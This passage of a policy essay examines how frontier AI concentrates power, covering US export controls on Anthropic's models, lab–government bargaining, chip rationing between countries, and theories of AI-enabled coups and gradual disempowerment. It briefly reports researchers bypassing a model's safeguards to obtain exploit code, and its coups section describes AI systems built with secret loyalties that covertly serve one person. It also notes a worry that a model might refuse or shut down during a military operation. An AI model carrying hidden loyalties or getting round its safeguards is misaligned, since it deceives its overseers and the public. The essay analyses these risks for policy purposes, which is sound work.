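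Labs have to take this seriously because the June controls took two of Anthropic's models offline worldwide for 18 days (Rasser, 2026, *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*). The controls also show how little a voluntary scheme limits a government that has other powers. Shortly before the controls, Trump had signed an order inviting labs to give security agencies early access to their models. Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) stressed that the order gave the government no authority to block a launch. But export law let officials do something very similar without first asking Congress or a judge.

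Export controls also hurt the government that imposes them. The administration wants other countries to depend on American AI, and every shutdown gives them a reason not to. A threat to impose controls for a few weeks is therefore more believable than a threat to impose them for a few years.

The reporting system may also work less well because Michael, who will receive the labs' reports of their own failures, has said publicly that he would use export controls against labs that don't cooperate. A company that has found an embarrassing jailbreak might reasonably wonder whether reporting it would bring help or a shutdown. Aviation regulators often deal with this problem by promising not to punish pilots who report honest mistakes, and the task force could make labs the same promise.

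So far the labs seem to have yielded a little by accepting the December deadlines. The threat might have persuaded them, but the deadlines are a small enough burden that they might have agreed without it.

### The cryptography findings

In early December the government needed information that only the labs had. Researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI, testing unreleased models, had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet, and they told the government. On 2 December the NSA urged everyone to move faster to "post-quantum" encryption, which rests on different mathematics, citing private disclosures from AI companies as a reason. Eight technology companies, including the two labs, backed the call.

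The NSA specializes in codes and is one of the world's leading employers of mathematicians, yet its public warning rested partly on what two private companies had told it. This is good evidence that labs now supply intelligence about threats as well as software.

Press reports said the NSA had also asked AI companies to pause their code-breaking research. The agency challenged those reports on 8 December, according to *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026), so exactly what it asked for is in dispute. Nobody has reported that the request came with a threat, although both companies knew by then what had happened to Anthropic in March and June.

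Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI issued a joint statement on 5 December that did not mention a request or a pause. They said they had restricted access to the findings and would not publish their methods or exactly when they had made the discoveries. They were also consulting the government about what to disclose and when. But they defended the research, saying that finding weaknesses early gives defenders time to act. They cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, who had argued that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries.

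If the NSA did ask for a pause, the labs agreed to secrecy instead. They may have had more leverage than Anthropic did in March, because two labs with the same findings took the same position and the government had nobody else to turn to. A single case isn't enough to establish this, and the labs also had a good argument that China's researchers will not stop looking for the same weaknesses just because Americans do.

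The administration presented the outcome as a success for partnership. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that the administration timed its own statement to match the labs'. Clayton said the companies must act responsibly "as they committed in the historic White House Accord". Although the accord has no penalties, officials can quote its promises, as Clayton did, when they want something else from the companies.

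Both sides wanted to calm people down, with some reason. Mixed messages earlier in the week had confused even security experts, and the price of Bitcoin had fallen sharply. But for some time a few company staff and officials had known about weaknesses in encryption that billions of people use, and they decided together what everyone else would hear. Secrecy is normal when a flaw has no fix yet, but it is also what concentration of power among a few labs and heads of state would look like in practice, and outsiders cannot check whether the group chose well.

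### China, where the state's hold is stronger

Segal writes that in China "there is little question that the Chinese Communist Party is in command." The Party sets the long-term strategy and steers private companies towards it. Its policy of military-civil fusion speeds the transfer of technologies such as AI to the armed forces. Segal accepts that companies and the state don't always want the same thing, but considers the stability of their relationship one of China's advantages in AI.

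The Party has power over Chinese companies mostly because their alternatives to cooperating are poor. A 2017 law requires Chinese organisations to cooperate with state intelligence work. In November 2020, regulators halted what would have been the largest share offering in history, by the payments company Ant Group, two days before trading was due to begin. Ant's founder, Jack Ma, had recently criticised the regulators in a speech. A Chinese lab that refused the army's terms could not expect a judge to rule that the consequences were unlawful retaliation, or an opposition party to support it.

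Chinese labs have some independence in practice. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3 for anyone to download, and neither Beijing nor Washington can recall those copies. The Party also needs its companies to keep up with American ones. Going by Segal's figures for the two countries, American companies had about five times as much high-end computing power in May 2025. If officials punished their best labs too often, China would fall further behind.

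The relationship between American labs and their government looks chaotic compared with China's. Within six months, the US government blacklisted a company, kept using its models, ordered contractors to remove them and then told the contractors to wait. This is a poor way to run procurement, but some of the chaos arose because a company could refuse the government and a judge could side with the company. Those are checks in the sense used here, and China's arrangement is more stable partly because it has fewer of them.

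### Capture, command or alliance

People who worry about labs and governments disagree about who is using whom.

One reading is that the firms capture the state, meaning that they end up steering the officials who are supposed to oversee them. A captured government would not have blacklisted one of the leading labs or taken its best models offline, but other evidence supports this reading. The accord required little of the companies, has no penalties, and lets them choose their own auditors. Segal warns that labs could set technical and safety standards that pre-empt or constrain what governments do later. Officials also rely on labs to explain the technology, and a lab can influence policy a great deal just by choosing what to explain. Michael himself is suspicious of companies that call for regulation, and suggests that they want the government to stop them so that their rivals don't get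 there first. Companies can also try to capture politicians with campaign money.

Those two events support the opposite reading, that the state commands the firms, as do the appeals court's ruling and the speed of the June order. But the state was divided. The Air Force wanted Anthropic's products gone while the NSA wanted to keep them, and a federal judge overruled the president. Commanding the firms too roughly can also do harm. Segal argues that politicising the relationship could slow American innovation and make other countries distrust American AI.

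A third reading is that the labs and the government strengthen each other. The government gets models, expertise and early warnings, while the labs get contracts, light regulation and a say in what the public hears. This exchange can concentrate power even if neither side prevails over the other, because the people who lose influence are those left out of it. Members of Congress complained in August that they were being left out, and most foreign governments have even less access.

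The third reading fits the autumn of 2026 best. The accord, the December deadlines and the joint handling of the cryptography findings all left the administration and the labs in a stronger position, and none required a vote in Congress. The command reading fits how the government treats one lab that defies it. Both can be true because the government can do without any single lab much more easily than without all of them. The labs therefore have much more influence as a group than individually, as long as they want the same thing.

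The case for regulatory capture would be stronger if the task force ended in February with only more voluntary promises, and weaker if Congress passed penalties that the labs had opposed.

### What nationalisation would change

A government that can take over a lab has another alternative to making a deal with it. This limits what the lab can demand, even if a takeover never happens, because the government can reject any terms that are worse for it than running the company itself.

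Nationalisation comes in degrees. The mildest form is buying a stake, as the US government did in August 2025 when it took about 10% of the chipmaker Intel. Aschenbrenner's "Project" would go further and turn the labs into something like defence contractors under government direction. Under full nationalisation, the state would own the labs.

An American president probably couldn't seize an AI lab without Congress. In 1952 Harry Truman seized most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War, and the Supreme Court ruled that he had no power to do so without congressional approval. The Constitution also requires the government to pay owners fairly for property it takes. Anthropic's investors alone have put in $141 billion and would expect a good deal more than that back.

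If the state owned a lab, the two would no longer bargain. Anthropic's two limits on military use would last only as long as officials wanted them to, and there would be no company to sue the government. The public might also learn less, because a government can classify what a private lab keeps secret for business reasons, and can prosecute people who reveal it.

Some checks might get stronger if a lab worked only for the state. Congress can question officials and cut their budgets more easily than it can control a private company, and government agencies have inspectors general and must answer requests for records. Funding would matter especially, because the lab would need Congress to pay its bills, whereas customers currently pay most of Anthropic's. The $69.8 billion that Anthropic owes within a year under its existing commitments is about 21 times what the federal government spent on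 non-defence AI research in 2025. Lawmakers who voted on that sum every year would have real power over the project, at least until its AI could earn money or supply itself.

Merging the labs would also end the rivalry between them, which could make the race less dangerous because no American lab would have to cut corners to beat another. But the government could no longer replace one lab with another, and outsiders would lose the independent models they might use to find a fault or a hidden loyalty in the state's model.

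The researchers would still be free to leave. No ordinary law can make someone invent a better training method, so the government would have to do some of its bargaining with the staff instead of the company. In 2026, a project would be in serious trouble if its best people resigned in protest, but that check weakens as AI takes over more of the research.

Nationalisation would transfer control of frontier models from unelected chief executives to a president whom voters can remove, which is an improvement if elections and courts keep working. If they don't, the president would control both the models and the army, and there would be no independent lab left that could refuse to supply the models.

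## How access to frontier AI is rationed between countries

Most countries have no frontier lab for their government to nationalise. They use frontier models that belong to foreign companies, and those companies' home governments can cut off access. Power can therefore concentrate in the few states that have frontier labs, as well as within individual states.

Woodward and Rogoyski take their figures for this imbalance from the *Sovereign AI Index* (2026), published by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. The index finds that the United States and China control about 90% of the compute used to train and run frontier AI, and that the fifty highest-ranked foundation models are all American or Chinese. These figures measure who builds and runs frontier AI, which is far more concentrated than who uses it. The 90% also combines two unequal shares. Segal's figures suggest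 that American companies had five times as much high-end computing power as Chinese ones in May 2025. If that ratio still holds, the United States has roughly 75% of the compute, China 15%, and all other countries 10%.

### Chips by licence

The US government rations chips as well as models. In January 2025 the Biden administration published a rule that sorted countries into three tiers. Eighteen close allies got preferential access, countries under arms embargoes got almost nothing, and the rest faced caps. The Trump administration dropped the rule in May 2025, before most of it took effect, and has since made deals country by country.

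The US Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026) describes a November deal that lets Qatar import up to 300,000 advanced chips through 2028, of which 200,000 are for data centres operated by American companies. The department will monitor who enters the buildings and who uses the chips remotely. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, the United Arab Emirates accepted limits on its cooperation with China as part of a similar deal.

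The Biden rule annoyed several allies, but at least they knew what access they had. Under the current approach, a country's supply depends much more on its relationship with the president.

### Eighteen days in June

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Both run on the same underlying model. Fable had strong safeguards and went on general sale, while Mythos had fewer and went to a small group of organisations for defensive security work.

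Three days later, at 5:21 pm in Washington, Anthropic received an order from the US government. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the order barred every foreign national from both models, including people living in the United States and the company's own foreign employees. The law firm HSF Kramer (2026) reports that Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply. The company couldn't reliably check its users' nationality, so it cut off everyone.

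The government never published the order, but Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out its legal basis. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick relied on two powers:

- The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security.
- An export regulation lets the department require a licence when a product might reach the military-intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia.

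Lutnick stretched both. The regulation concerns particular countries, but he applied it to Canadians and Germans too. The department had never before treated an AI model itself as controlled technology. Companies had also relied on three advisory opinions it issued between 2009 and 2014 for the view that using software remotely isn't an export. A bill to extend export controls to remote access passed the House in January by 369 votes to 22 and was still pending in the Senate in November. Congress would have little need for that bill if Lutnick already had the power. An Anthropic customer with staff in Canada sued on similar grounds, but 18 days gave the court very little time to rule.

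The reason for the order is also in dispute. Researchers at Amazon, which both invests in Anthropic and competes with it, had bypassed Fable's safeguards and got the model to identify software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models could find the same flaws, and that every model the company tested could write the same code. A senior official told Fox Business, in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, that the real problem was how Anthropic had responded to the government's concerns. Tech Policy Press mentions a single-source report that officials also feared a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos.

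Anthropic's tests make the Amazon finding look like a weak reason for a worldwide ban. Access by a Chinese group, if it happened, would be a much stronger reason. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) notes that some people suspected the government of targeting Anthropic because of its feud with the Pentagon. Outsiders can't rule that out without seeing the letter.

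### How the allies reacted

European officials mostly objected to being treated like everybody else. Thomas Regnier, who speaks for the European Commission on technology, challenged anyone to name "a more trusted partner than Europe". The EU was about to join Pax Silica, an American-led alliance to secure supplies of AI chips and minerals (Bertuzzi, 2026, *AI takes centre stage at G7*). Macron was glad that Washington recognised the danger of frontier models, but called its response "strictly nationalist" (Newsday, 2026). He promised more money for French AI in case cooperation broke down.

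He also appealed to American self-interest, arguing that nobody would buy American AI if Washington might shut it off at any moment (Stargardter, 2026, *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access*). Al Majalla's *The G7 grapples with the politics of AI access* (2026) describes the "trusted partners" scheme that leaders discussed around the Évian lunch as a compromise between American restrictions and European pressure.

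The first trusted partners were American. On 26 June Lutnick exempted certain organisations from the ban on Mythos 5, and Anthropic said the government had approved some US organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure. Lutnick lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 was available worldwide again the next day. Foreign organisations that wanted Mythos 5 still had to wait while Anthropic and the government worked out who could have it.

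### What the president gained

Lutnick lifted the controls in return for commitments from Anthropic. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) lists the terms in Lutnick's letter. Anthropic agreed to look for security risks and fix them, report malicious activity to the government, and cooperate on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models. Lutnick could reimpose the controls if the company fell short or circumstances changed. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to some new models, along with staff and computing power to help test them. Some of this continued existing work, but the commitments extended to models that didn't exist yet, although the order had covered only two products.

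OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at the government's request, without being ordered to. In July 2026, CNBC reported in *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* that officials were choosing which companies could use the newest models, although a White House official denied that the White House approves releases. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* describes American companies competing for a place on the list without clear rules for getting one.

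Foreign customers were in a weaker position than Anthropic, which could at least negotiate. They had no vote in the United States, and buying through a big cloud company didn't help, because the order applied to the supplier of the model. Their governments could do little except lobby Trump.

Woodward and Rogoyski compare the order to a "chokepoint", a term from the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman for a state's ability to cut others off from a network that runs through its territory. Farrell and Newman also describe a "panopticon" effect, in which the state can watch what passes through the network. The US government gained a little of this ability in June. Anthropic keeps Fable customers' data for 30 days to investigate misuse and has agreed to tell the government about significant misuse it finds, which would presumably include misuse by foreigners.

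Washington can also influence what allies know about the models. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026) relays a Telegraph report that the administration had asked labs not to give Britain's AI Security Institute new models before release. The administration reversed the request in October. While the request stood, Britain may have needed American permission to test new models before release, although it is one of the few foreign governments with the staff to test frontier models.

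This leverage has limits. Customers could still use Anthropic's older models and its rivals' models during the ban. A longer ban, or one that covered every American lab, would hurt customers far more, but it would also drive them away. The United States stopped degrading the civilian GPS signal in 2000 but kept the ability to deny it in a crisis, and Europe and China still built their own satellite navigation systems at great expense. Frontier AI is harder to duplicate because a model falls behind in months, whereas a satellite works for years.

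### What other countries can do instead

A country can try to build its own frontier lab, but a cluster of 100,000 chips, a typical size for frontier work in 2026, costs $3 billion to $5 billion, excluding electricity and researchers' pay. The United Arab Emirates has reportedly put about $148 billion into AI at home and abroad since early 2024 and has its own family of open-weight models, Falcon. It still needs American chips and American permission to import them. About 70% of the national projects in the *Sovereign AI Index* have a foreign partner, usually an American one. Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that no country besides the two leaders is on a credible path to developing frontier AI independently.

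Countries can also share the cost of computing power. The EU originally planned four or five "gigafactories" of about 100,000 chips each. Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, spoke of seven in November, according to Xinhua's *EU leaders discuss AI competitiveness, agree on Ukraine peace talks team* (2026). Seven of that size would hold about 700,000 chips, not many more than the 550,000 already in one of Elon Musk's data centres, Colossus 2. Europe would control who uses the gigafactories, but it would still import the chips, and its industrial electricity costs about twice as much as America's. Member states would also have to agree on who gets priority when there isn't enough computing power for everyone.

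Open-weight models are much cheaper. For tens of millions to the low hundreds of millions of dollars, a government can run one on its own machines for sensitive work, and nobody abroad can switch it off. The model would be a few months behind the frontier, and further behind in hacking and perhaps in defending against it. CEPA, a think tank, argues that the June ban sent European and Asian customers looking for less erratic suppliers, and that Chinese open-weight models are an obvious choice. The Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* predicts something similar.

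A country that relies on open-weight models needs somebody to keep releasing new ones. Beijing could tell Chinese labs to stop. Washington was reportedly considering restrictions on Chinese open-weight models in July, and OpenAI and Anthropic were lobbying officials about them. Microsoft, Nvidia and other companies publicly defended open weights that month. The administration reportedly exempted American open-weight models from its review of frontier models (Hess, 2026, *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review*). A government can guard against losing access by downloading the weights now and making sure it has the chips to run them.

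China also offers a diplomatic alternative. Its premier, Li Qiang, proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025, and 29 countries, about 15% of the UN's members, signed up in Shanghai a year later, according to *AI: ‘Handoverism’. Who Decides?* (Parekh, 2026). Joining could give a small country a say in standards and better relations with Chinese suppliers, but not a frontier lab, and Beijing would still decide what Chinese labs may export. A second supplier is useful to a government that fears being cut off by Washington, but only as long as Washington and Beijing disagree.

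### What Trump and Xi agreed

When Xi Jinping visited the United States in September 2026, the two supplier governments agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). The channel is the most concrete result of their talks so far, because outsiders can eventually check whether it exists and is used. The White House also said the leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

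They met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, with vaguer results. Trump said afterwards that they had agreed some "joint guardrails" were needed, but gave no details. China's official account said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", as Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026).

The most specific claim came from Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who said in a television interview the next day that the leaders want humans involved in all military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) found no such agreement in any written statement from the talks. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) adds that neither side has explained how it would work.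 "Involved" could mean that an officer chooses each target, or only that an officer approved the software in advance.

In November 2024, by contrast, Joe Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments included this in their written summaries. Bessent's version covers far more decisions but has much less official backing.

### Whether two capitals are better than one

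Power is less concentrated when two rival countries supply frontier AI than when one does, because a country that dislikes American terms can try China's. The bargaining model from the previous section gives a rough idea of how much this could matter. Suppose access to American models is worth 100 to a country, access to Chinese models is worth 60, and an old open-weight model is worth 20. If the United States loses nothing by refusing access, the country keeps 80 of the 100 when it can credibly turn to China. If China and the United States impose the same terms, leaving the old model as the only alternative, the country keeps 60. These numbers are invented, but any agreement between the two suppliers on whom to supply would reduce what the country keeps.

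Agreements that restrain only the American and Chinese governments might make countries such as Brazil and Kenya safer without taking anything from them. Examples are a rule that keeps humans in charge of American and Chinese weapons and a working channel for the two governments to communicate about incidents. The two governments also have 90% of the computing power between them, so they could slow a dangerous race without first persuading 190 others.

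The United States and the Soviet Union drafted most of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, which let them and three other countries keep their nuclear weapons while every other country that joined gave up the right to build any. The treaty probably made nuclear war less likely, but it also made a hierarchy of states permanent. The other countries got something in return, including help with civilian nuclear power, and they could refuse to sign. India, Pakistan and Israel refused, and all three built weapons. A country that refused a deal on AI between the United States and China would find it harder to develop frontier AI itself if it had to buy its chips from one of them.

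So far the United States and China are mostly competing. The United States tightened its restrictions on chip exports to China just before the Shenzhen meeting, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI* (2026). Their agreement doesn't limit anyone else's access to AI, but it leaves a lot to the discretion of Trump and Xi. Because it is a spoken understanding, they can reinterpret or drop it without asking anybody, while an American treaty needs the votes of two-thirds of the Senate.

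## How AI lets leaders do without other people's cooperation

Even Trump and Xi can't carry out a large decision alone. They need soldiers to fight, officials to apply the rules, workers to keep the country running and taxpayers to pay for it. If enough of these people refuse, the decision fails. The fourth of the five claims is that AI could do their jobs, so their refusal would matter much less.

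People have stopped seizures of power by refusing to cooperate. In March 1920, soldiers who opposed the new German republic occupied Berlin and declared Wolfgang Kapp chancellor. Civil servants ignored his orders, a general strike shut down the city, and Kapp gave up after four days. In August 1991, Soviet hardliners put Mikhail Gorbachev under house arrest, but an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within three days.

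### The arithmetic of refusal

Suppose an order needs 1,000 people, each has an independent 1% chance of refusing, and one refusal is enough to stop it. The chance that everyone complies is 0.99^1000, or about 0.004%. If the order needs only ten people, the chance is 0.99^10, or about 90%.

| People the order needs | Each refuses with probability 0.1% | 1% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 99% | 90% | 35% |
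| 100 | 90% | 37% | 0.003% |
| 1,000 | 37% | 0.004% | practically zero |

These assumptions are very artificial. One refusal rarely stops an order, because a commander can send someone else. An order might still work if up to 50 of the 1,000 people refuse. In that case, if each person has a 1% chance of refusing, about ten refuse and the order almost always succeeds. If the chance is 10%, about 100 refuse and the order almost always fails. Needing many people to carry out an order therefore protects mainly against orders that a sizeable minority finds intolerable.

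People also don't decide independently. If all 1,000 do what one popular general does, there is only one decision, and the order succeeds 99% of the time however many people it needs. In practice, refusals often spread, as they did in Berlin. Leaders also try to prevent refusals by promoting loyal people and punishing the rest.

AI changes both how many people must cooperate and how independently they decide. If a government replaces 990 of the 1,000 with copies of one model, the copies will mostly respond to an order in the same way, so whoever trains the model largely decides in advance how all 990 will respond. This could also work against the leader, because a model trained to refuse illegal orders might refuse in all 990 places at once. The Pentagon has a similar worry about Claude shutting down during an operation.

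### Who a leader has to keep happy

Selectorate theory, developed by the political scientist Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and three colleagues, explains how the number of people a leader needs affects everyone else. The *selectorate* is the set of people with an institutional say in choosing the leader. The *winning coalition* is the smallest group whose support keeps the leader in power. In a democracy, this coalition is roughly the voters a party needs to win, while in a military dictatorship it might be a few dozen generals. Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues write in *Political Institutions, Policy Choice and the Survival of Leaders* that leaders put more emphasis on effective public policy when the winning coalition is larger.

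This is because leaders can reward supporters in two ways. They can hand out private benefits, such as cash and well-paid posts, which go only to the coalition. Or they can provide public goods, such as clean water and honest courts, which everybody gets. Suppose a leader has a budget of 1,000 and could spend all of it on a public good worth 5 to each person:

| Size of winning coalition | Private benefit per supporter | Value of the public good to each supporter | What supporters prefer |
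|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 5 | Private benefits |
| 100 | 10 | 5 | Private benefits |
| 200 | 5 | 5 | No preference |
| 1,000 | 1 | 5 | The public good |

Real leaders provide a mix of public goods and private benefits, but the example shows how AI labour could change their incentives. If a ruler needs 1,000 soldiers and officials, clean water is the cheapest way to please them. If AI takes over 950 of those jobs, the ruler can give each of the remaining 50 people private benefits worth 20. The ruler then has little reason to provide clean water, even though it is as useful to the country as before.

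A small coalition is also more loyal if the selectorate is large, because a supporter who helps a challenger might not get a place in the challenger's coalition. If the challenger needs 50 people and chooses them at random from 1,000, the supporter's chance of getting a place is only 5%.

Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and Siverson argue that leaders find it harder to stay in office in the mostly democratic systems where good policy wins political support. A president who wanted to stay in office permanently would therefore prefer to depend on fewer people's support.

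Kevin Clarke and Randall Stone challenged the evidence for the theory in 2008, objecting to the method used to separate the effect of coalition size from other influences. Morrow, Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues (2008) accepted that criticism but maintained that coalition size predicts the amount of public goods and private benefits leaders provide.

In a working democracy, replacing officials with AI doesn't shrink the winning coalition, since a candidate needs as many votes as before. AI matters more if a leader ignores an election result, because it reduces the number of people whose cooperation the leader needs.

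A ruler who depends on AI still has to keep on good terms with whoever can update it, switch it off or supply its chips. These people now work mainly for frontier labs, their cloud providers and a few chip companies. A leader who no longer needed a million officials might therefore depend more on a few technology executives, which would make those executives much more powerful than they are now.

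### Forces loyal to one person

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, apply this reasoning to sudden seizures of power. They consider AI that surpasses top human experts in areas such as strategic planning, weapons development and hacking. The likeliest plotters, in their view, are the leaders of frontier AI projects, heads of state and military officials. They describe three risk factors:

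- *Singular loyalty.* Leaders replace soldiers or officials with AI systems that obey one person.
- *Secret loyalty.* AI systems appear to serve the law or an institution, but covertly serve whoever arranged this when they were built.
- *Exclusive access.* A few people have the use of AI abilities that nobody else can match.

Each risk factor weakens a different check on power. AI systems with singular loyalty to a leader can replace people who might refuse orders, secret loyalties make a power grab hard to notice in time, and exclusive access to AI leaves rivals without the means to resist. If developers used a few compromised systems to build the rest, they could corrupt the whole AI workforce. After a coup, the new rulers could use AI to break strikes and even replace their own supporters, leaving challengers almost nobody to win over.

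But plotters would need time and many people's cooperation to build a force of armed machines. Engineers would have to build the machines, officers to test them and legislators to fund them, and any of these people could ask whose orders the machines will follow. The machines would also need people to load, repair and move them. Davidson and colleagues accept that armed forces will be cautious about fully autonomous systems, but think competition between countries could easily rush them into adopting these systems.

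This objection is strong for the next few years, but it weakens if the handover happens in many small steps. A soldier ordered to fire on a crowd knows what is at stake, but an official approving a software contract probably sees an ordinary purchase. The plotter in the arithmetic above still needs 1,000 people, but each is much less likely to refuse because nobody has asked them to do anything obviously wrong. Davidson and colleagues therefore want safeguards, including AI from several independent suppliers for critical systems, in place before governments hand over such work.

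### A bureaucracy that follows one set of instructions

A president could gain a lot of power from AI without robots or a coup. American legal scholars have long argued over the "unitary executive" theory, which holds that the Constitution gives all executive power to the president, who may therefore direct and dismiss the officials who exercise it. In *The Unitary Artificial Executive*, law professor Alan Rozenshtein (2025) addresses the theory's practical side, arguing that human limitations still constrained presidents when their powers grew in the past, and that AI removes those constraints.

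A president can personally check only a small fraction of the government's decisions. The US government has about two million civilian employees and around 4,000 political appointees, or one appointee for every 500 employees. If every employee made just one decision a year, a president who spent one minute checking each, eight hours every day, would need more than eleven years to get through a single year's decisions. So officials have to use their own judgement, and presidents often complain that they use it badly. A government that ran its casework through one AI model could apply the president's instructions to every case by changing a few paragraphs of text.

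Many people would call it an improvement if AI made leaders less dependent on officials. Voters chose the president, not the officials who quietly delay policies they dislike. Officials can also be corrupt or prejudiced, and may give different answers to two people with identical claims. Software leaves records, and a judge who finds an automated rule unlawful can strike it down for everyone at once. An instruction to a machine has no more legal force than the same instruction to a person.

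Australia's Robodebt scheme shows that automation can remove checks by staff, but also that courts can still stop a government afterwards. From 2015 the government used a crude automated calculation to claim that people had received too much in welfare payments. It wrongly demanded over A$1.7 billion from more than 430,000 people. Staff would have caught many of the errors, but the scheme had removed most of their checks to save money. The courts eventually provided an effective remedy because every case used the same method, which the government had to abandon. That took until November 2019, and many people had paid by then.

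There is a good case for presidential control when the president's instructions are lawful. But an official can refuse an unlawful instruction before anyone gets hurt, while a court usually acts afterwards. If no official had to choose between obeying the president and obeying a judge, a president who ignored the courts would have even less to fear from them.

### What oil states suggest

An automated government would still need money, but Drago and Laine (2025) argue in *The Intelligence Curse* that AI will make non-human factors of production, such as land and capital, more important than people. They expect powerful actors to then lose their incentive to invest in ordinary people, just as some resource-rich states neglect their citizens. Companies would first freeze entry-level hiring and then lay off staff at progressively higher levels, a process *The Intelligence Curse* calls "pyramid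 replacement".

The comparison comes from research on "rentier states", which get most of their income from a resource instead of from taxes on their people. The Carnegie Endowment (2017) points mainly to oil, because it brings in a lot of money, is the easiest industry to tax and needs large initial investments, which encourage state ownership. Frontier AI also needs very large investments, and a government could collect taxes from a few large companies more easily than from millions of workers.

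In *Political Survival and Endogenous Institutional Change*, Bueno de Mesquita and Smith say that leaders who fear a revolution can restrict freedom of assembly and information or appease people with more public goods, and that their choice depends partly on where the government gets its revenue. If protests keep people from working, a government that depends on their labor loses income, so its leader has to be more careful about provoking them than a leader who can hold out on oil revenue.

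Many countries with large natural resources have stayed democratic. Norway found large amounts of oil in 1969, more than fifty years after all adults had gained the vote, and it saves most of the proceeds in a public fund. Canada and the United States are among the largest oil producers. Botswana became rich on diamonds and has held regular elections since independence in 1966, and its ruling party handed over power when it lost in 2024. Most published research finds that resource wealth harms democracy, but a substantial minority of credible studies find no effect, an effect only in some places or periods, or a benefit.

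Some rentier states do provide for their citizens. Kuwait gives them free healthcare and a good chance of a government job, though they have much less political say than Norwegians. In Equatorial Guinea, a small elite took much of the oil money and most people stayed poor. The analogy therefore gives more reason to fear that people will lose influence than to predict that everyone will become poor.

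Norway had strong institutions before it found oil, and they survived the windfall, which is encouraging for today's democracies. But Norway still taxes its workers heavily, and it still needs nurses, engineers and soldiers because oil money can't do their work. If AI could bring in that kind of revenue and also do the work, even Norway would no longer be much of a precedent.

### Losing influence without a plot

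*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a risk that requires neither coup plotters nor, as the intelligence curse does, powerful people who stop caring about everyone else. It argues that economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well for two reasons. People steer them deliberately, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. These systems also depend on human work and thought, so one that treats people too badly eventually stops functioning. That dependence is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

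Competition could then wear it away. A company that keeps humans in charge of every decision loses business to one that lets AI decide faster. A government that insists on human analysts worries about a rival that doesn't. Each choice is reasonable for the person who makes it, but together they leave the state less dependent on its citizens in three ways:

- *Taxes* come increasingly from the profits of AI, so the state has less reason to educate people and help them earn.
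- *Security forces* need fewer recruits and can predict protests, so the state has less reason to fear the public.
- *Laws* become harder for people to understand or challenge, because AI does more of the drafting and interpreting.

One reply is that people would still have the vote. A majority that was losing its income could tax the owners of AI and share out the money, as democracies already do with other wealth. If the change were gradual, they would have many elections to do it. Reuters' *Fed's Barr* (2026) reports that a backlash against the rapid AI build-out helped swing the November midterm elections, so American voters can evidently respond long before they become powerless.

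Kulveit and colleagues answer that redistribution could make the problem worse. A government depends on workers when it lives on their taxes, but it gains leverage over them if it pays everyone an income from AI profits. Redistribution would then solve an economic problem by making people rely even more on the state, just as the state came to need them less. This objection is serious but not decisive. Pensioners depend on the state for much of their income and contribute little labour, yet politicians in most democracies are very reluctant to cut pensions. Pensioners have this power because they can vote, so it depends on elections continuing.

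*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such gradual scenarios, notes that they also assume AI keeps progressing without interruption while people lose power. War, regulation, a chip shortage or technical difficulties could interrupt that progress.

The theory also doesn't fit neatly with the idea that a few people will be in charge. Kulveit and colleagues expect politicians to ask AI which laws to pass, how to write them and even what existing law says. A president who relied on AI for all of that might only be signing decisions that the AI had in effect made. Labs and heads of state could then hold concentrated power only temporarily, before their leaders lose control too.

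### What workers' share of income shows

The intelligence curse and gradual disempowerment both start from the premise that AI will take over work and the income will go to whoever owns the AI. American figures for 2026 appear to fit this premise. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026), the labour share, the percentage of output that workers receive as pay and benefits, was 52.8% in nonfarm businesses in the second quarter, the lowest since the series began in 1947. Using a broader measure that covers the whole economy, Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026) reports that 2026 is on track to be the only year since 1929 in which workers got less than half of US income.

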